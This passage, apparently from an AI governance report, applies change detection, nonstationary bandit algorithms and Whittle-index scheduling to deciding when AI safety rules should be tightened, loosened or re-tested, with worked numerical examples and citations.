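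Late detection leaves people under a rule that is too weak, and while progress is fast, each extra month may be worse than the last. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of CUSUM for such cases, developed by the engineer Vincent Poor. It treats each month of delay as β times as harmful as the month before and adds log β to every monthly score. If harm grows in proportion to time horizons that double every 105 days, β is about 1.22 and log β is 0.2.

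The bonus makes false alarms more likely, so the threshold has to rise from 3 to about 4.2 to keep them at one every ten years. By the approximation used earlier, this increases the average delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 6.4 to 6.7 months. But the standard deviation of the delay falls from about 3.8 months to about 3.2. When harm compounds, avoiding the occasional very long delay is worth a slightly longer average delay.

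Harm may also depend on timing. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, set alarm thresholds for detecting attacks on a water network, where an attack does more damage when demand is high. They add the cost of investigating false alarms to the damage done before detection, and assume that the attacker picks the worst moment. Making the detector more sensitive at critical times and less sensitive at others gives the defender a lower total loss than any fixed threshold. A company could similarly lower its threshold in the months before a major release.

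The best argument for a sensitive alarm is that the first response to it can have little downside. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this case for rules about process, such as requiring developers to register large models with the government. These rules let the government see much more, and their downside is negligible compared with the risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise argues that being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is far worse than building evaluation capacity too early. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* models how fast society should adopt a technology while it learns about the risks. In that model, if damages are large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth makes the best pace of adoption slower. All three arguments depend on a small *F* or a large *D*.

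One argument for requiring strong evidence before raising an alarm is that a needless restriction is certain to sacrifice concrete benefits of AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which itself favours regulation, quotes critics who would postpone rules aimed at existential risk until regulators know more. Restrictions also tend to outlast the reasons for them, so a false alarm may lead to years of lost benefits as well as an unnecessary review. This argument is strongest where harm is gradual and reversible, because society can then make up for responding late. It is much weaker where failures spread. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of an AI system connected to critical infrastructure, whose failure could quickly damage other safety-critical systems, and concludes that cost-benefit analysis can itself sometimes support precaution.

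Much of this disagreement is about which response the alarm triggers. Suppose a review and a restriction would each prevent harm worth 100 if the shift is real. A review that costs 1 is then justified once the probability of a shift reaches about 1%, but a restriction that costs 50 is justified only above 50%. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* accepts this and calls for careful cost-benefit analysis before any rule that stops developers from deploying models. A single alarm threshold would be too high for the review or too low for the restriction, which is the main argument for graded responses.

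### Tightening and loosening a rule

A company also has to decide when to relax a rule it has tightened. Let *F* now be the loss from a year under a needlessly strict rule, and *D* the loss from a year under one that is too weak. Let *p* be the probability that the strict rule is needed. If changing the rule caused no loss of its own, the strict version would be better whenever *p* exceeded *F*/(*F* + *D*). If *D* is ten times *F*, this threshold is about 9%, so the company should tighten the rule when *p* rises above 9% and loosen it only when it is at least 91% sure that the strict version is not needed.

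A single level causes trouble when *p* hovers around it, because every small movement reverses the rule. Each reversal has a cost, *K*, for new tests, new procedures and retrained staff. Tightening saves *pD* − (1 − *p*)*F* over the year, and loosening saves the same amount with the sign reversed. A change is worth making only if it saves more than *K*, which gives two levels:

- tighten when *p* > (*F* + *K*)/(*F* + *D*);
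- loosen when *p* < (*F* − *K*)/(*F* + *D*).

With *F* = 1, *D* = 10 and *K* = 0.5, the company tightens its rule when *p* reaches about 14% and loosens it when *p* falls below about 5%. Between those levels, it keeps its current rule. Suppose *p* over eight quarters is 8%, 10%, 8%, 11%, 7%, 14%, 8% and 4%. A company that starts with the weaker rule and uses a single level of 9% would change rules six times. With two levels, it would change rules twice, tightening in the sixth quarter and loosening in the eighth.

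Evidence for loosening is also harder to collect. A strict rule may prevent the incidents that would show it is necessary, so a quiet year is weak evidence that the danger has passed. Records of AI capability are no better, because a pause in progress produces no new data points. If an alarm has put *p* at 50%, the company needs evidence of 21 to 1 against the danger to reach the lower level, and a few quiet quarters rarely provide that much. Scheduled tests of whether the strict rule is still necessary are a better source of evidence.

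The conclusion that loosening needs more certainty than tightening depends on the assumption that *D* is larger than *F*, which is not always true. Consider a compute threshold that has come to cover many harmless models. If including them for another year would do four times as much harm as wrongly exempting them, the dividing line, before counting *K*, is an 80% probability that they are dangerous. The regulator should therefore exempt them as soon as it is more than 20% sure that they pose no danger.

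### How large a safety margin must be

Even a well-chosen alarm comes after the change, and the company then needs lead time to decide on a new measure and put it in place. AI systems keep improving throughout. A rule therefore has to stay safe over an advance of

safety margin = pace of progress × (detection delay + lead time).

The best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year on the ECI. If detection and preparation take six months each, the margin is 14 points, or 28 if the pace has doubled.

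The formula has to use the pace after the shift. Suppose a company assumed the old pace and allowed a margin of 14 points. At the doubled pace, models gain 14 points in the six months before the alarm, so the margin is used up before the company starts preparing its response.

Detection also takes longer when the change is smaller. In the earlier example with quarterly releases, under the least favourable conditions, a doubled slope took four releases to detect and a slope 1.4 times the old one took eleven.

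| Pace after the shift | Detection delay | Lead time | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 6 months | 6 months | 14 points |
| 28 points a year | 6 months | 6 months | 28 points |
| 28 points a year | 12 months | 6 months | 42 points |
| 19.6 points a year | 33 months | 6 months | 64 points |

The mildest acceleration needs the largest margin, 64 points, because it goes unnoticed for so long. The old trend would have produced 46 of those points in the same time. A company can limit the delay with a scheduled review, which doesn't depend on an alarm. If someone checks the rule against current models every year, the delay cannot exceed 12 months, and the margin falls to 29 points.

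The formula covers steady progress, so the margin also needs an allowance for sudden jumps and uncertain scores. Reasoning models first appeared 4.7 points above the older trend, and the score of the newest record-setting model is uncertain by about 3 points either way. Adding both to the 28-point margin gives about 36. If progress is measured in time horizons, the margin is a multiple instead of a number of points. With one year for detection and preparation, horizons that double every seven months grow 3.3-fold. At twice that pace, they grow 10.8-fold.

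A wide margin also has a drawback. If the pace stays at 14 points a year, a 28-point margin triggers stronger measures a year earlier than a 14-point margin would, so the rule itself produces a year-long false alarm.

At 28 points a year, each month the company spends on detection or preparation uses up 2.3 points of margin. Lowering the alarm level speeds up detection but adds false alarms, while drafting and testing the next measure in advance shortens the lead time without adding any. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) supports early preparation, based on a simulation of AI development under ten versions of how safety research might work. Rules that moved computing power into safety research early reduced risk most consistently, and one kind lowered the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. Rules that only delayed development, and did so late, reduced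 risk under narrower conditions, for example if safety research becomes more productive as AI models improve.

### Many indicators at once

A company that watches benchmarks, staff surveys, spending and incidents has several chances to notice a shift, but each measure it watches can also raise a false alarm. Suppose it runs ten independent detectors, each of which gives one false alarm every ten years on average. Together they give about one a year, and the chance of at least one in any year is 63%.

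The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated rate of false alarms equally among the detectors. To keep the total at one false alarm in ten years, each of the ten detectors may raise one only once in a hundred years. In the monthly example, this adds 4.4 months to the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. With the safety margin shrinking by 28 points a year, it loses about 10 points during the added delay.

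The ten detectors need not have equal shares of the tolerated false alarms. If missing a change in help with biological weapons would be the worst error, the detector for that change could have half, with the other nine splitting the rest. By the simple delay law, the correction would then add 1.4 months to that detector's delay and 5.8 months to each of the others', compared with 4.6 months for every detector under equal shares.

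*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) makes the correction less strict when several indicators show evidence of change. Each indicator has an e-detector, the betting-style score that limits false alarms under weak assumptions. Suppose there are ten indicators and the company wants at least 120 months on average before a false alarm. An indicator must reach a score of 1,200 to count as changed on its own. If two reach 600 each, both count, and if five reach 240 each, all five do. The indicators need not be independent, provided each score remains valid for someone who also sees the others.

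Dandapanthula and Ramdas also prove a limit on what any such correction can achieve. If a detector is certain to give a false alarm eventually, and the user stops at the first alarm when nothing has changed, every change it reports is false, however long the alarm took to arrive. They therefore divide the expected error by the expected time spent monitoring. Someone who plans to monitor for 100 months and will accept a 5% error would allow 0.05% per month.

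If the company only needs to know whether any indicator has changed, not which one, it can pool the evidence. Halme and Koivunen describe a detector that adds up the CUSUM scores of all the indicators. When ten independent indicators all shift together, they supply evidence ten times as fast as one. Pooling works much less well when only one of them changes, because noise from the other nine hides the signal. In their simulations with 100 data streams, the methods that were fastest at detecting a change in one stream lost their advantage as the number of affected streams grew. A general acceleration in AI would probably raise most indicators, but a new ability to help with weapons might raise only one, so a company worried about both needs a pooled detector and a separate one for each indicator.

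Capability indicators are rarely independent, since many test the same few models. When a new model suits the current style of benchmark, several detectors can raise a false alarm together. False alarms then come less often than once a year but in clusters, and the agreement among detectors makes each cluster look more convincing than it should. Dividing the tolerated false alarms by ten is then too strict, because ten detectors that always move together produce no more separate false alarms than one. The company can instead simulate all ten on past data, keeping their correlations intact, and set the alarm levels from the false alarms that result.

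## Nonstationary bandits and the choice between old and new policies

The detectors described so far monitor results that arrive whichever safety rule is in force. Finding out which of two rules works better is harder, because a company mostly sees the results of the rule it uses. Statisticians call this the bandit problem, after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits". Someone chooses repeatedly among options and learns an option's payoff only by trying it. William Thompson posed the problem in 1933 for drug testing, where treating a patient with one drug does not show how they would have done on the other.

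Suppose a company chooses each quarter between a light set of safety tests (rule A) and a fuller, more expensive set (rule B). The payoff combines the harm prevented and the cost of testing on a scale from 0 to 1. Rule A averages 0.6 and rule B averages 0.5. Regret is the payoff lost compared with always choosing the rule that was best at the time. Over 40 quarters, always using B gives a regret of 4. Trying each rule for ten quarters and then staying with A gives a regret of 1.

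Now suppose that AI progress speeds up after quarter 20. The light tests start to miss dangerous abilities, and A's average falls to 0.3 while B's stays at 0.5. Using A for 20 quarters and then B earns 22 on average. A company that stays with A throughout earns 18, a regret of 4. Staying with B throughout earns 20, the most any single rule could earn, but its regret is still 2 because switching from A to B would have earned more.

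### Why a good learner can adapt slowly

A standard method for payoffs that never change is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. In each round it gives every option a score and chooses the highest:

score = average payoff so far + √(log *t* / 2*n*),

where *t* is the number of rounds so far and *n* is the number of times the method has tried the option. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. After 40 rounds, an option tried 36 times with an average of 0.6 scores 0.83, while an option tried 4 times with an average of 0.5 scores 1.18, so the method tries the second one again. As results accumulate, it tries the worse option less and less often, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

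Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that this efficiency makes a method vulnerable to change. If its expected regret over *T* rounds is *R* when nothing changes, then payoffs can change so that its expected regret is at least of order *T*/*R*. If the method tries the worse option *n* times and the *T* rounds are divided into *n* equal stretches, at least one stretch contains no more than one trial of that option. If the option becomes the best during that stretch alone, the method will probably fail to detect the change, and it loses the difference in payoff for about *T*/*n* rounds.

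For UCB over 10,000 rounds, log *T* is about 9, so a badly timed change can cause regret on the order of 1,000, ignoring constants. A method that explored more could limit both kinds of regret to the order of √*T*, or 100. No method can guarantee less than that, even if payoffs change only twice.

Garivier and Moulines also simulated 10,000 rounds with three options. The first had an average reward of 0.5 throughout, and the second 0.3. The third averaged 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it averaged 0.9. UCB switched to the third option quickly because it had tried that option so little that the bonus was still large. After round 5,000, it took a very long time to switch back. By then the third option had produced about 2,000 good results, and without the bonus it would take another 8,000 rounds at 0.4 to bring the average down to 0.5. A long good record under old conditions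 can delay the revision of a safety rule in the same way.

### Forgetting old results

One remedy is to give old results less weight. Discounted UCB multiplies each result's weight by a factor γ for every round since. With γ = 0.9, a result from ten rounds ago counts for 35% of a new one, and all results together never weigh more than ten new ones. If the method has not tried an option recently, that option's results lose weight, so its uncertainty bonus grows until the method tries it again.

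Sliding-window UCB forgets more abruptly, using only the last τ rounds. A short window makes the method keep retrying poor options, which adds regret of order (*T* log τ)/τ. A long window leaves it with outdated results for up to τ rounds after each change, so *L* changes can add as much as *L*τ. Balancing these two sources of regret gives a window of order √(*T* log *T*/*L*) and a total regret of order √(*LT* log *T*). For 10,000 rounds and two changes, Garivier and Moulines's formula gives a window of 429 rounds. In their simulations, both forgetting methods reacted to the changes much faster than UCB, but the user has to set γ or τ by guessing how many changes will occur.

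Counting changes also works badly when payoffs drift a little in every round. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, instead limit the total amount of change. They take the largest change in any option's average payoff in each round and require the sum of these changes to stay within a variation budget *V*. If rule A's average payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.3, it adds 0.3 to the sum whether it falls overnight or over five years.

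They prove that the lowest regret any method can guarantee is of order *V*^(1/3)*T*^(2/3). Suppose the *T* rounds are divided into blocks of *m* rounds, and in each block one randomly chosen option has an average reward ε higher than the others. If ε is about 1/√*m*, no method can reliably find the better option before the block ends, so regret is about *m*ε = √*m* per block and *T*/√*m* in total. Shorter blocks increase the total regret, but each new block uses about ε of the budget *V*, so *T*/*m* blocks use about *T*/*m*^(3/2). Setting this equal to *V* gives blocks of (*T*/*V*)^(2/3) rounds and a total regret of *V*^(1/3)*T*^(2/3).

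A simple method comes close to this limit by restarting on a fixed schedule, each time discarding everything it has learned. With two options and 1,000 rounds, Besbes and colleagues' formula gives a restart every 112 rounds for a budget of 1 and every 28 rounds for a budget of 8.

The average loss per round is of order (*V*/*T*)^(1/3). If payoffs keep changing at a steady rate, *V* grows in proportion to *T*, and the average loss does not shrink, however long the learner continues. Halving the loss requires payoffs to change eight times more slowly. Companies have some control over the rate of change, because it depends partly on how a rule is worded. The rule "test every six months" gets worse as AI progress speeds up, while "test whenever time horizons have grown 1.8-fold" can stay about as good at any pace of progress, provided that the company can measure time horizons promptly.

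### Restarting after an alarm

The alternative is to keep all the results until a change detector sounds an alarm. Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, combined UCB with CUSUM, the detector that adds up evidence of a change. Their method, CUSUM-UCB, works as follows:

1. It uses the first results from each option to estimate a baseline.
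2. In most rounds it chooses the option with the highest UCB score, but in a small fraction α of rounds it picks an option at random.
3. It feeds each result to that option's own CUSUM, which looks for both rises and falls.
4. If the CUSUM sounds an alarm, the method deletes that option's history and learns its payoff afresh.

The number of rounds this method spends on a worse option is at most roughly

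(changes + false alarms) × relearning time + changes × detection delay + rounds of random choice.

A false alarm therefore requires as much relearning as a real change does. The guarantee applies when changes are far enough apart for the method to estimate a new baseline between them, the user knows the smallest change worth detecting, and each payoff is either a success or a failure.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a log of clicks on Yahoo! news articles. With five articles, the regret of three forgetting methods grew in proportion to time for most of the run, while CUSUM-UCB's regret grew roughly as *T*^0.69. With 100 articles, CUSUM-UCB's exponent rose to 0.85. They tuned all these methods using some knowledge of the data, which a company choosing a safety rule would not have.

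Later methods need less prior knowledge. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2018) introduces M-UCB, which compares the older and newer halves of an option's latest results and restarts learning for every option if they differ enough. In the paper's experiments, M-UCB had at most half the regret of the best rival. Its tuning still depends on the number of changes and the size of the smallest one that matters. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) introduces GLR-klUCB, which needs neither because it estimates the size of the change from the data. The proof of its near-optimal regret covers only large, well-separated changes, though the method also did well in simulations outside those conditions.

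All three methods use forced exploration, which means they set aside some rounds for trying every option, including those that look poor. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, show that even an excellent detector needs this, because UCB tries a poor option so rarely that collecting enough results to detect a change could take time proportional to the length of the whole run.

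They also show how much exploration is worthwhile. Exploring in a fraction α of rounds costs up to α*T*. If there are *A* options and the detector needs *d* results from one of them, detection takes about *Ad*/α rounds. With *L* changes, the combined cost is

α*T* + *LAd*/α,

which is smallest when α = √(*LAd*/*T*). For one change, two options and a detector that needs five results, the best fraction is about 3% over 10,000 rounds and 50% over 40.

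Nobody knows *L* in advance, so Huang and colleagues increase exploration after each alarm. It rises by 41% after the first and has doubled by the third. They reason that an environment that has changed several times will probably change again. A company could similarly re-test alternatives to its rules more often after each confirmed regime shift. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) presents a more general version of this design and reports consistent gains over rival methods in nine types of bandit problem.

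### Which changes need a restart

Auer, Gajane and Ortner (2019), in *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm*, were the first to achieve regret of order √(*LT*), up to a logarithmic factor, without knowing the number of changes *L*. With two options, their method AdSwitch alternates between them until one is clearly better. It then mostly uses that one, but at random times it alternates again to check whether the gap between them has changed. Each check is designed to detect a change of a particular size, and a check for a change half as large starts half as often and lasts four times as long.

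This guarantee depends on the number of changes in payoffs, however small they are. Suppose payoffs drift by a total of 1 over 1,000 rounds, changing slightly every round. Ignoring constants, √(*LT*) is then about 1,000, which guarantees nothing, while the variation bound, *V*^(1/3)*T*^(2/3), is 100. If payoffs instead change by 1 in a single jump, √(*LT*) is about 32 and the variation bound is still 100.

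Many changes do not affect which option to choose. In *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, Suk and Kpotufe (2021) therefore count only changes after which no previously good option is still good. With *K* options, they treat an option as unsafe if, over some stretch of *n* rounds, it has lost at least √(*Kn*) compared with the best choice in each round. This threshold is about what a learner would lose to noise anyway. A significant shift occurs once every option has been unsafe at some time since the previous significant shift. Until then, at least one option has stayed below the threshold throughout, and a learner that finds it does not need to start again.

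With two options, one whose reward is 0.1 below the best becomes unsafe after about 200 rounds, and one whose reward is 0.5 below becomes unsafe after 8. A brief change in which option is best therefore does not count as a significant shift. Suk and Kpotufe prove that their method achieves regret of order √(*L*′*T*), up to logarithmic factors, where *L*′ is the unknown number of significant shifts. To achieve this, the method has to retry discarded options on a random schedule.

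| Method | How it adapts | What the guarantee requires | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window UCB | Ignores old rounds | Number of changes known | √(*LT* log *T*) |
| Scheduled restarts | Starts again at fixed intervals | Variation budget known | *V*^(1/3)*T*^(2/3) |
| CUSUM-UCB | Relearns one option after an alarm | Number and smallest size of changes known | √(*LT* log(*T*/*L*)) |
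| GLR-klUCB | Relearns after an alarm | Changes large and well separated | √(*LT* log *T*) |
| AdSwitch | Relearns everything after a check finds a change | Neither number nor size known | √(*LT* log *T*) |
| Suk and Kpotufe's method | Relearns everything when no safe option remains | Neither number nor size known | √(*L*′*T*), with extra logarithms |

A safety rule does not always need revision when one of its assumptions fails. If companies start training models in a new way but the existing tests still find the same dangers, the rule can stay because no available alternative does better. A review should check whether the old conditions still hold and also compare the current rule with its alternatives under the new conditions.

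### From bandit methods to safety rules

Scheduled restarts resemble a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it. But a restart keeps all the options and discards the old evidence about them, whereas officials can renew an expiring rule on the strength of its old record. To get the benefit of a restart, the officials' review has to give more weight to results from recent models and obtain new results for the alternatives.

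A revision trigger resembles the change detector in a bandit algorithm. After an alarm, the algorithm compares the options again without assuming that any particular one has become best. A revision trigger should likewise start a review with new tests, which may show that the current rule is still the best option.

Forced exploration is like continuing to test alternatives to the current rule. A company that tests its models every six months could also test some of them after three, and record whether the extra test found anything that the normal schedule would have found too late. The company then sees the results of both schedules, whereas a gambler never sees what the other machine would have paid. This extra information can greatly reduce regret. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier method that also observes some options it did not choose, and has regret of order *L* log *T*. With *L*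 = 2 changes in *T* = 10,000 rounds, that is about 18, compared with 141 for √(*LT*), ignoring constants. Companies can compare testing schedules and alarm levels in this way, but not safeguards whose effect appears only when real attackers try to get past them.

Whether forgetting or detection suits AI better depends on how AI changes. Detection works well when conditions stay stable for long periods between abrupt shifts, because it can then use everything learned since the last shift. Forgetting suits steady drift, where there is no abrupt shift to detect. Epoch AI compared eight curves and could not determine whether AI progress changed pace once or has been speeding up continuously. This uncertainty is a reason to have both a revision trigger and a review date.

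After an alarm, a company must also decide how many rules to reopen. Huang and colleagues discard the history of every option, citing evidence that selective resets have no clear advantage for a learner that knows nothing in advance about how options change together. *Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes* (2026) assumes that options come in classes, and its method resets only the affected class. With high probability, the method resets a class no more often than that class changes. Likewise, a company that knows its biology and cybersecurity tests rest on separate assumptions can revise one without reopening the other.

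### Where the analogy fails

Bandit guarantees concern long runs, but a safety rule may have only a few dozen rounds. In the example with rules A and B, if each quarter produced only a success or a failure, it would take about 200 quarters of each rule to tell a payoff of 0.6 from one of 0.5 with reasonable confidence. The fall in A's payoff isn't a significant shift by Suk and Kpotufe's definition, because a gap of 0.2 would have to last 50 quarters and only 20 remain.

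Cao and colleagues' formula for M-UCB leads to the same conclusion. With two options and 40 rounds, guaranteed detection requires 102 results from a single option, even if the payoff falls from 1 to 0. Methods often do better than their guarantees, but some do worse. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) examined MASTER, a general-purpose method with an optimal guarantee, and found its change detector ineffective in runs of up to at least 1.24 billion rounds. The orders of regret therefore can't be used to set a review date. The case for testing alternatives also holds in short runs, because a company can't notice that an alternative has improved if it never collects evidence about it.

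Bandit methods also assume that each choice reveals its payoff immediately. The main benefit of a safety rule is the harm it prevents, which is hard to observe. Suppose a weak rule allows a catastrophe with a probability of 1% a year, and a strong one reduces this to 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe favour the strong rule by only 1.09 to 1, and it would take about 330 such years to reach 20 to 1. The higher cost of the strong rule, however, is visible every quarter. A method that learned only from visible payoffs would settle on the weak rule because it is cheaper, and keep it until a catastrophe happened. Companies therefore have to use other signals of how well a rule works, such as near misses and deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards, though these can also be misleading.

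Regret adds up losses as if later gains could make up for them. Huang and colleagues assume a maximum loss per round, and note that without one the worst-case regret can be infinite. An irreversible catastrophe breaks this assumption and may also leave no later rounds. The risk of catastrophe also makes forced exploration dangerous. If trying a weaker safeguard carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each time, trying it in 3% of 10,000 rounds gives about a 26% chance of at least one. A company can still try stricter rules in practice, since any harms they cause are mostly recoverable, and study weaker ones in simulations or on models it has not released. It also should not wait for losses to accumulate to √(*Kn*) before acting, because the first loss may be irreversible.

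Most of this theory also assumes that changes in payoffs do not depend on what the learner does. Suk and Kpotufe assume an "oblivious" opponent, who fixes the whole sequence of changes in advance. *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (2026) makes the same assumption. Suk and Kpotufe also cite a proof that one of the strongest guarantees, which would hold for any number of switches without the learner knowing that number in advance, is impossible if the opponent can react to the learner's choices. AI developers do react to safety rules. For example, if a rule counts only training compute, a developer has a reason to improve capabilities by using more compute when running the model, so the rule helps cause the shift that makes it obsolete.

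## Restless bandits and the choice of which risks to re-test

A company or testing institute has to watch for several dangers at once, such as models that could help build a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or work for long periods without supervision. Testing one area thoroughly can occupy specialists for weeks, while models keep improving in the others. The longer an area goes untested, the less reliable its last clean result becomes.

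This is a restless bandit problem, in which a decision-maker can examine only a few options at a time while the rest keep changing unseen. In the classic bandit problem, an option changes only when the decision-maker chooses it. Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, recounts how Gittins and Jones solved an important version of the classic problem. They gave each option a score, computed from that option alone, and proved that always choosing the option with the highest score is optimal. In 1988, Peter Whittle extended the problem to options that change even when they aren't chosen. His examples included aircraft tracking enemy submarines and doctors treating a virus that keeps mutating.

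The bandit methods for choosing between safety rules needed no model of when payoffs would change, but Whittle's method requires the decision-maker to know how likely each option is to change.

Testing wherever the expected benefit this month is largest can fail, as Le Ny, Dahleh and Feron (2008) show in *Multi-UAV Dynamic Routing with Partial Observations using Restless Bandit Allocation Indices*. In their example, a drone can visit one of two sites each period. Site 1 always yields a reward of 1. Site 2 yields 3 every other period, but the drone's operator does not know which periods those are and estimates the chance of a reward now at slightly under a third. Site 1 therefore has a slightly higher expected reward this period. Visiting site 2 first is still better overall, by about a third of site 1's reward per visit, because it reveals the pattern one period sooner.

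### Whittle's method

Suppose an evaluator has ten risk areas and enough staff to test two a month. Whittle's method has four steps:

1. **Relax the limit.** Require two tests a month on average, instead of exactly two every month. The best schedule under this looser limit is at least as good as the best real one, so it shows how much any schedule could achieve.
2. **Add a subsidy.** Pay the evaluator an imaginary amount λ for each area left alone in a month. At the right λ, the evaluator chooses to test two areas a month on average. The areas then no longer compete for staff, so the evaluator can solve each area's problem separately.
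3. **Compute the index.** An area's Whittle index is the subsidy at which testing it now and leaving it alone are equally good.
4. **Restore the limit.** Each month, test the two areas with the highest indices.

A high index means that the evaluator would need a large payment to skip the area.

### Two risk areas, one test a month

Let each area be in one of two states. Either the safety rule's assumptions about it still hold, or they have changed. If the chance of a change is *q* each month, the probability that the area has changed after *n* untested months is

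*p*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Suppose biology has a 5% chance of changing each month and cybersecurity has a 15% chance. After six months without a test, the probability that biology has changed is about 26%. For cybersecurity, it reaches about 28% after only two months.

Now let an unnoticed change do harm *c* each month until a test finds it, and let a test cost *K*. After a test, the evaluator updates the safeguards if necessary and the count of untested months restarts. A test also forgoes the subsidy λ, so testing every *n* months has an average monthly cost of

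[*K* + λ + *c*(*p*(1) + … + *p*(*n*))] / *n*.

Testing after *n* months and waiting one more are equally good when this average is the same for *n* and *n* + 1. Solving for λ gives the index:

*W*(*n*) = *c*[*n* × *p*(*n* + 1) − *p*(1) − … − *p*(*n*)] − *K*.

If tests were free and both areas had *c* = 1, the index would be 0.84 for biology six months after a test and 0.34 for cybersecurity two months after one, although the probabilities of a change are almost equal. Biology's index is higher because a biology test stays informative for longer. Two months after a test, the probability of a change is back to 28% in cybersecurity but only 10% in biology.

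Biology tests may also cost more, for example because they need trials with human novices. In the next table, a biology test costs 8 and a cybersecurity test costs 1.

| Months untested | Cybersecurity, harm of 10 a month | Biology, harm of 10 a month | Biology, harm of 30 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −7.5 | −6.6 |
| 2 | 2.4 | −6.6 | −3.9 |
| 3 | 5.2 | −5.3 | just below 0 |
| 4 | 8.3 | −3.7 | 4.9 |
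| 6 | 15.1 | 0.4 | 17.3 |

A negative index means that the test is not yet worth its cost, even if staff are available. If a change in either area would do the same harm, cybersecurity after two months (2.4) comes before biology after six (0.4), because the biology test is expensive. If a biology change would do three times as much harm, biology comes first after only four months, even though its chance of having changed is then 19%, compared with 28% for cybersecurity.

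With the larger harm and one test a month, the index produces a repeating schedule of three cybersecurity tests and then one biology test. The combined loss from harm and testing averages 8.14 a month. An evaluator who ranked the areas by expected harm this month would alternate between them, and the average loss would be 8.85. Testing biology every third month instead of every fourth gives 8.16, so a small error in the schedule adds little to the loss.

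### Indexability and the exact problem

The method requires each area to be indexable, meaning that as the subsidy rises, the set of states in which the evaluator should leave the area alone only grows. If an area were worth skipping at a subsidy of 2 but worth testing at 3, no single number could describe its priority. The two-state example is indexable because *W* rises with every untested month, so a larger subsidy always means a longer wait. Whittle found cases that are not indexable, and Weber (2013), in *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*, calls the general conditions "somewhat mysterious".

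An index is attractive because the exact problem grows so quickly. Ten areas, each last tested between one and twelve months ago, can be in about 62 billion combinations of states. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994) proved in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control* that restless bandits are PSPACE-hard even when every change is predictable. This means the problem is at least as hard as any that can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, however long the solution takes. Computer scientists regard PSPACE-hardness as stronger evidence of intractability than NP-hardness. In the 1999 journal version, *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis class the problem as PSPACE-complete.

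These results concern restless bandits in general, but an evaluator's problem may be small. With four areas, each last tested 1 to 24 months ago, there are 331,776 possible combinations, which an ordinary computer can handle. An evaluator with so few areas can compute the best schedule directly and use the index to explain it.

Direct computation is also a useful check, because the best guarantees for the index concern large numbers of options. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, let the number of projects and the number of workers grow in proportion. In the limit, the best real schedule earns as much per project as the best schedule under Whittle's relaxed constraint. The index policy also earns this much if the mix of project states settles over time. In Weber's example where the mix does not settle, the index policy earns 9.9993 per project instead of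 10.

With few options, the index policy can do very badly. *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (2007) gives an example with two machines and one repair crew that cannot leave a job unfinished. Whenever the valuable machine is running, the index policy sends the crew to the other one, so the crew is often busy when the valuable machine breaks. The policy can end up with an arbitrarily small share of the achievable reward. An evaluator could make the same mistake by starting a long, low-stakes round of tests just before a major model release.

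*Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (2022) gives another example of failure, in which some options give a reward once and others give a slightly smaller reward every time. The index ranks the one-time reward higher. If each period counts 1% less than the one before and the repeated reward is 1% smaller than the one-time reward, the best policy collects 99 times as much reward as the index policy.

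The index policy has done well in problems closer to re-testing. *A near-optimal maintenance policy for automated DR devices* (2014) studied a few crews inspecting many devices that adjust electricity demand and can fail without anyone noticing. In simulations with reasonably clear meter readings, the index policy came within 3.95% of the optimum. Liu, Weber and Zhao found an explicit formula for the index when acting on an option resets it, as a test does here, in *Indexability and whittle index for restless bandit problems involving reset processes*. They also proved that the index policy is optimal when all the options behave alike.

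These results all concern average reward. *Risk-Aware Decision Making in Restless Bandits* (2024) develops an index for decision-makers who also want to avoid rare, very bad outcomes, and tests it on machines whose failures can be severe. An evaluator worried about catastrophes has the same reason to consider more than average reward.

### When the rates are guesses

Nobody knows the monthly chance that a risk area will change, and it is hard to estimate from a short record. Twelve monthly tests that find no change are consistent, at 95% confidence, with any monthly chance from 0 to 22%.

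A ranking can hold even when the rates are uncertain. In the example with the larger biology harm, biology after six months still ranks above cybersecurity after two months if biology's true rate is 2% (an index of 3.5 against 2.4) or 10%. An evaluator can check the ranking across the rates that experts consider plausible and refine only the estimates that could change the order.

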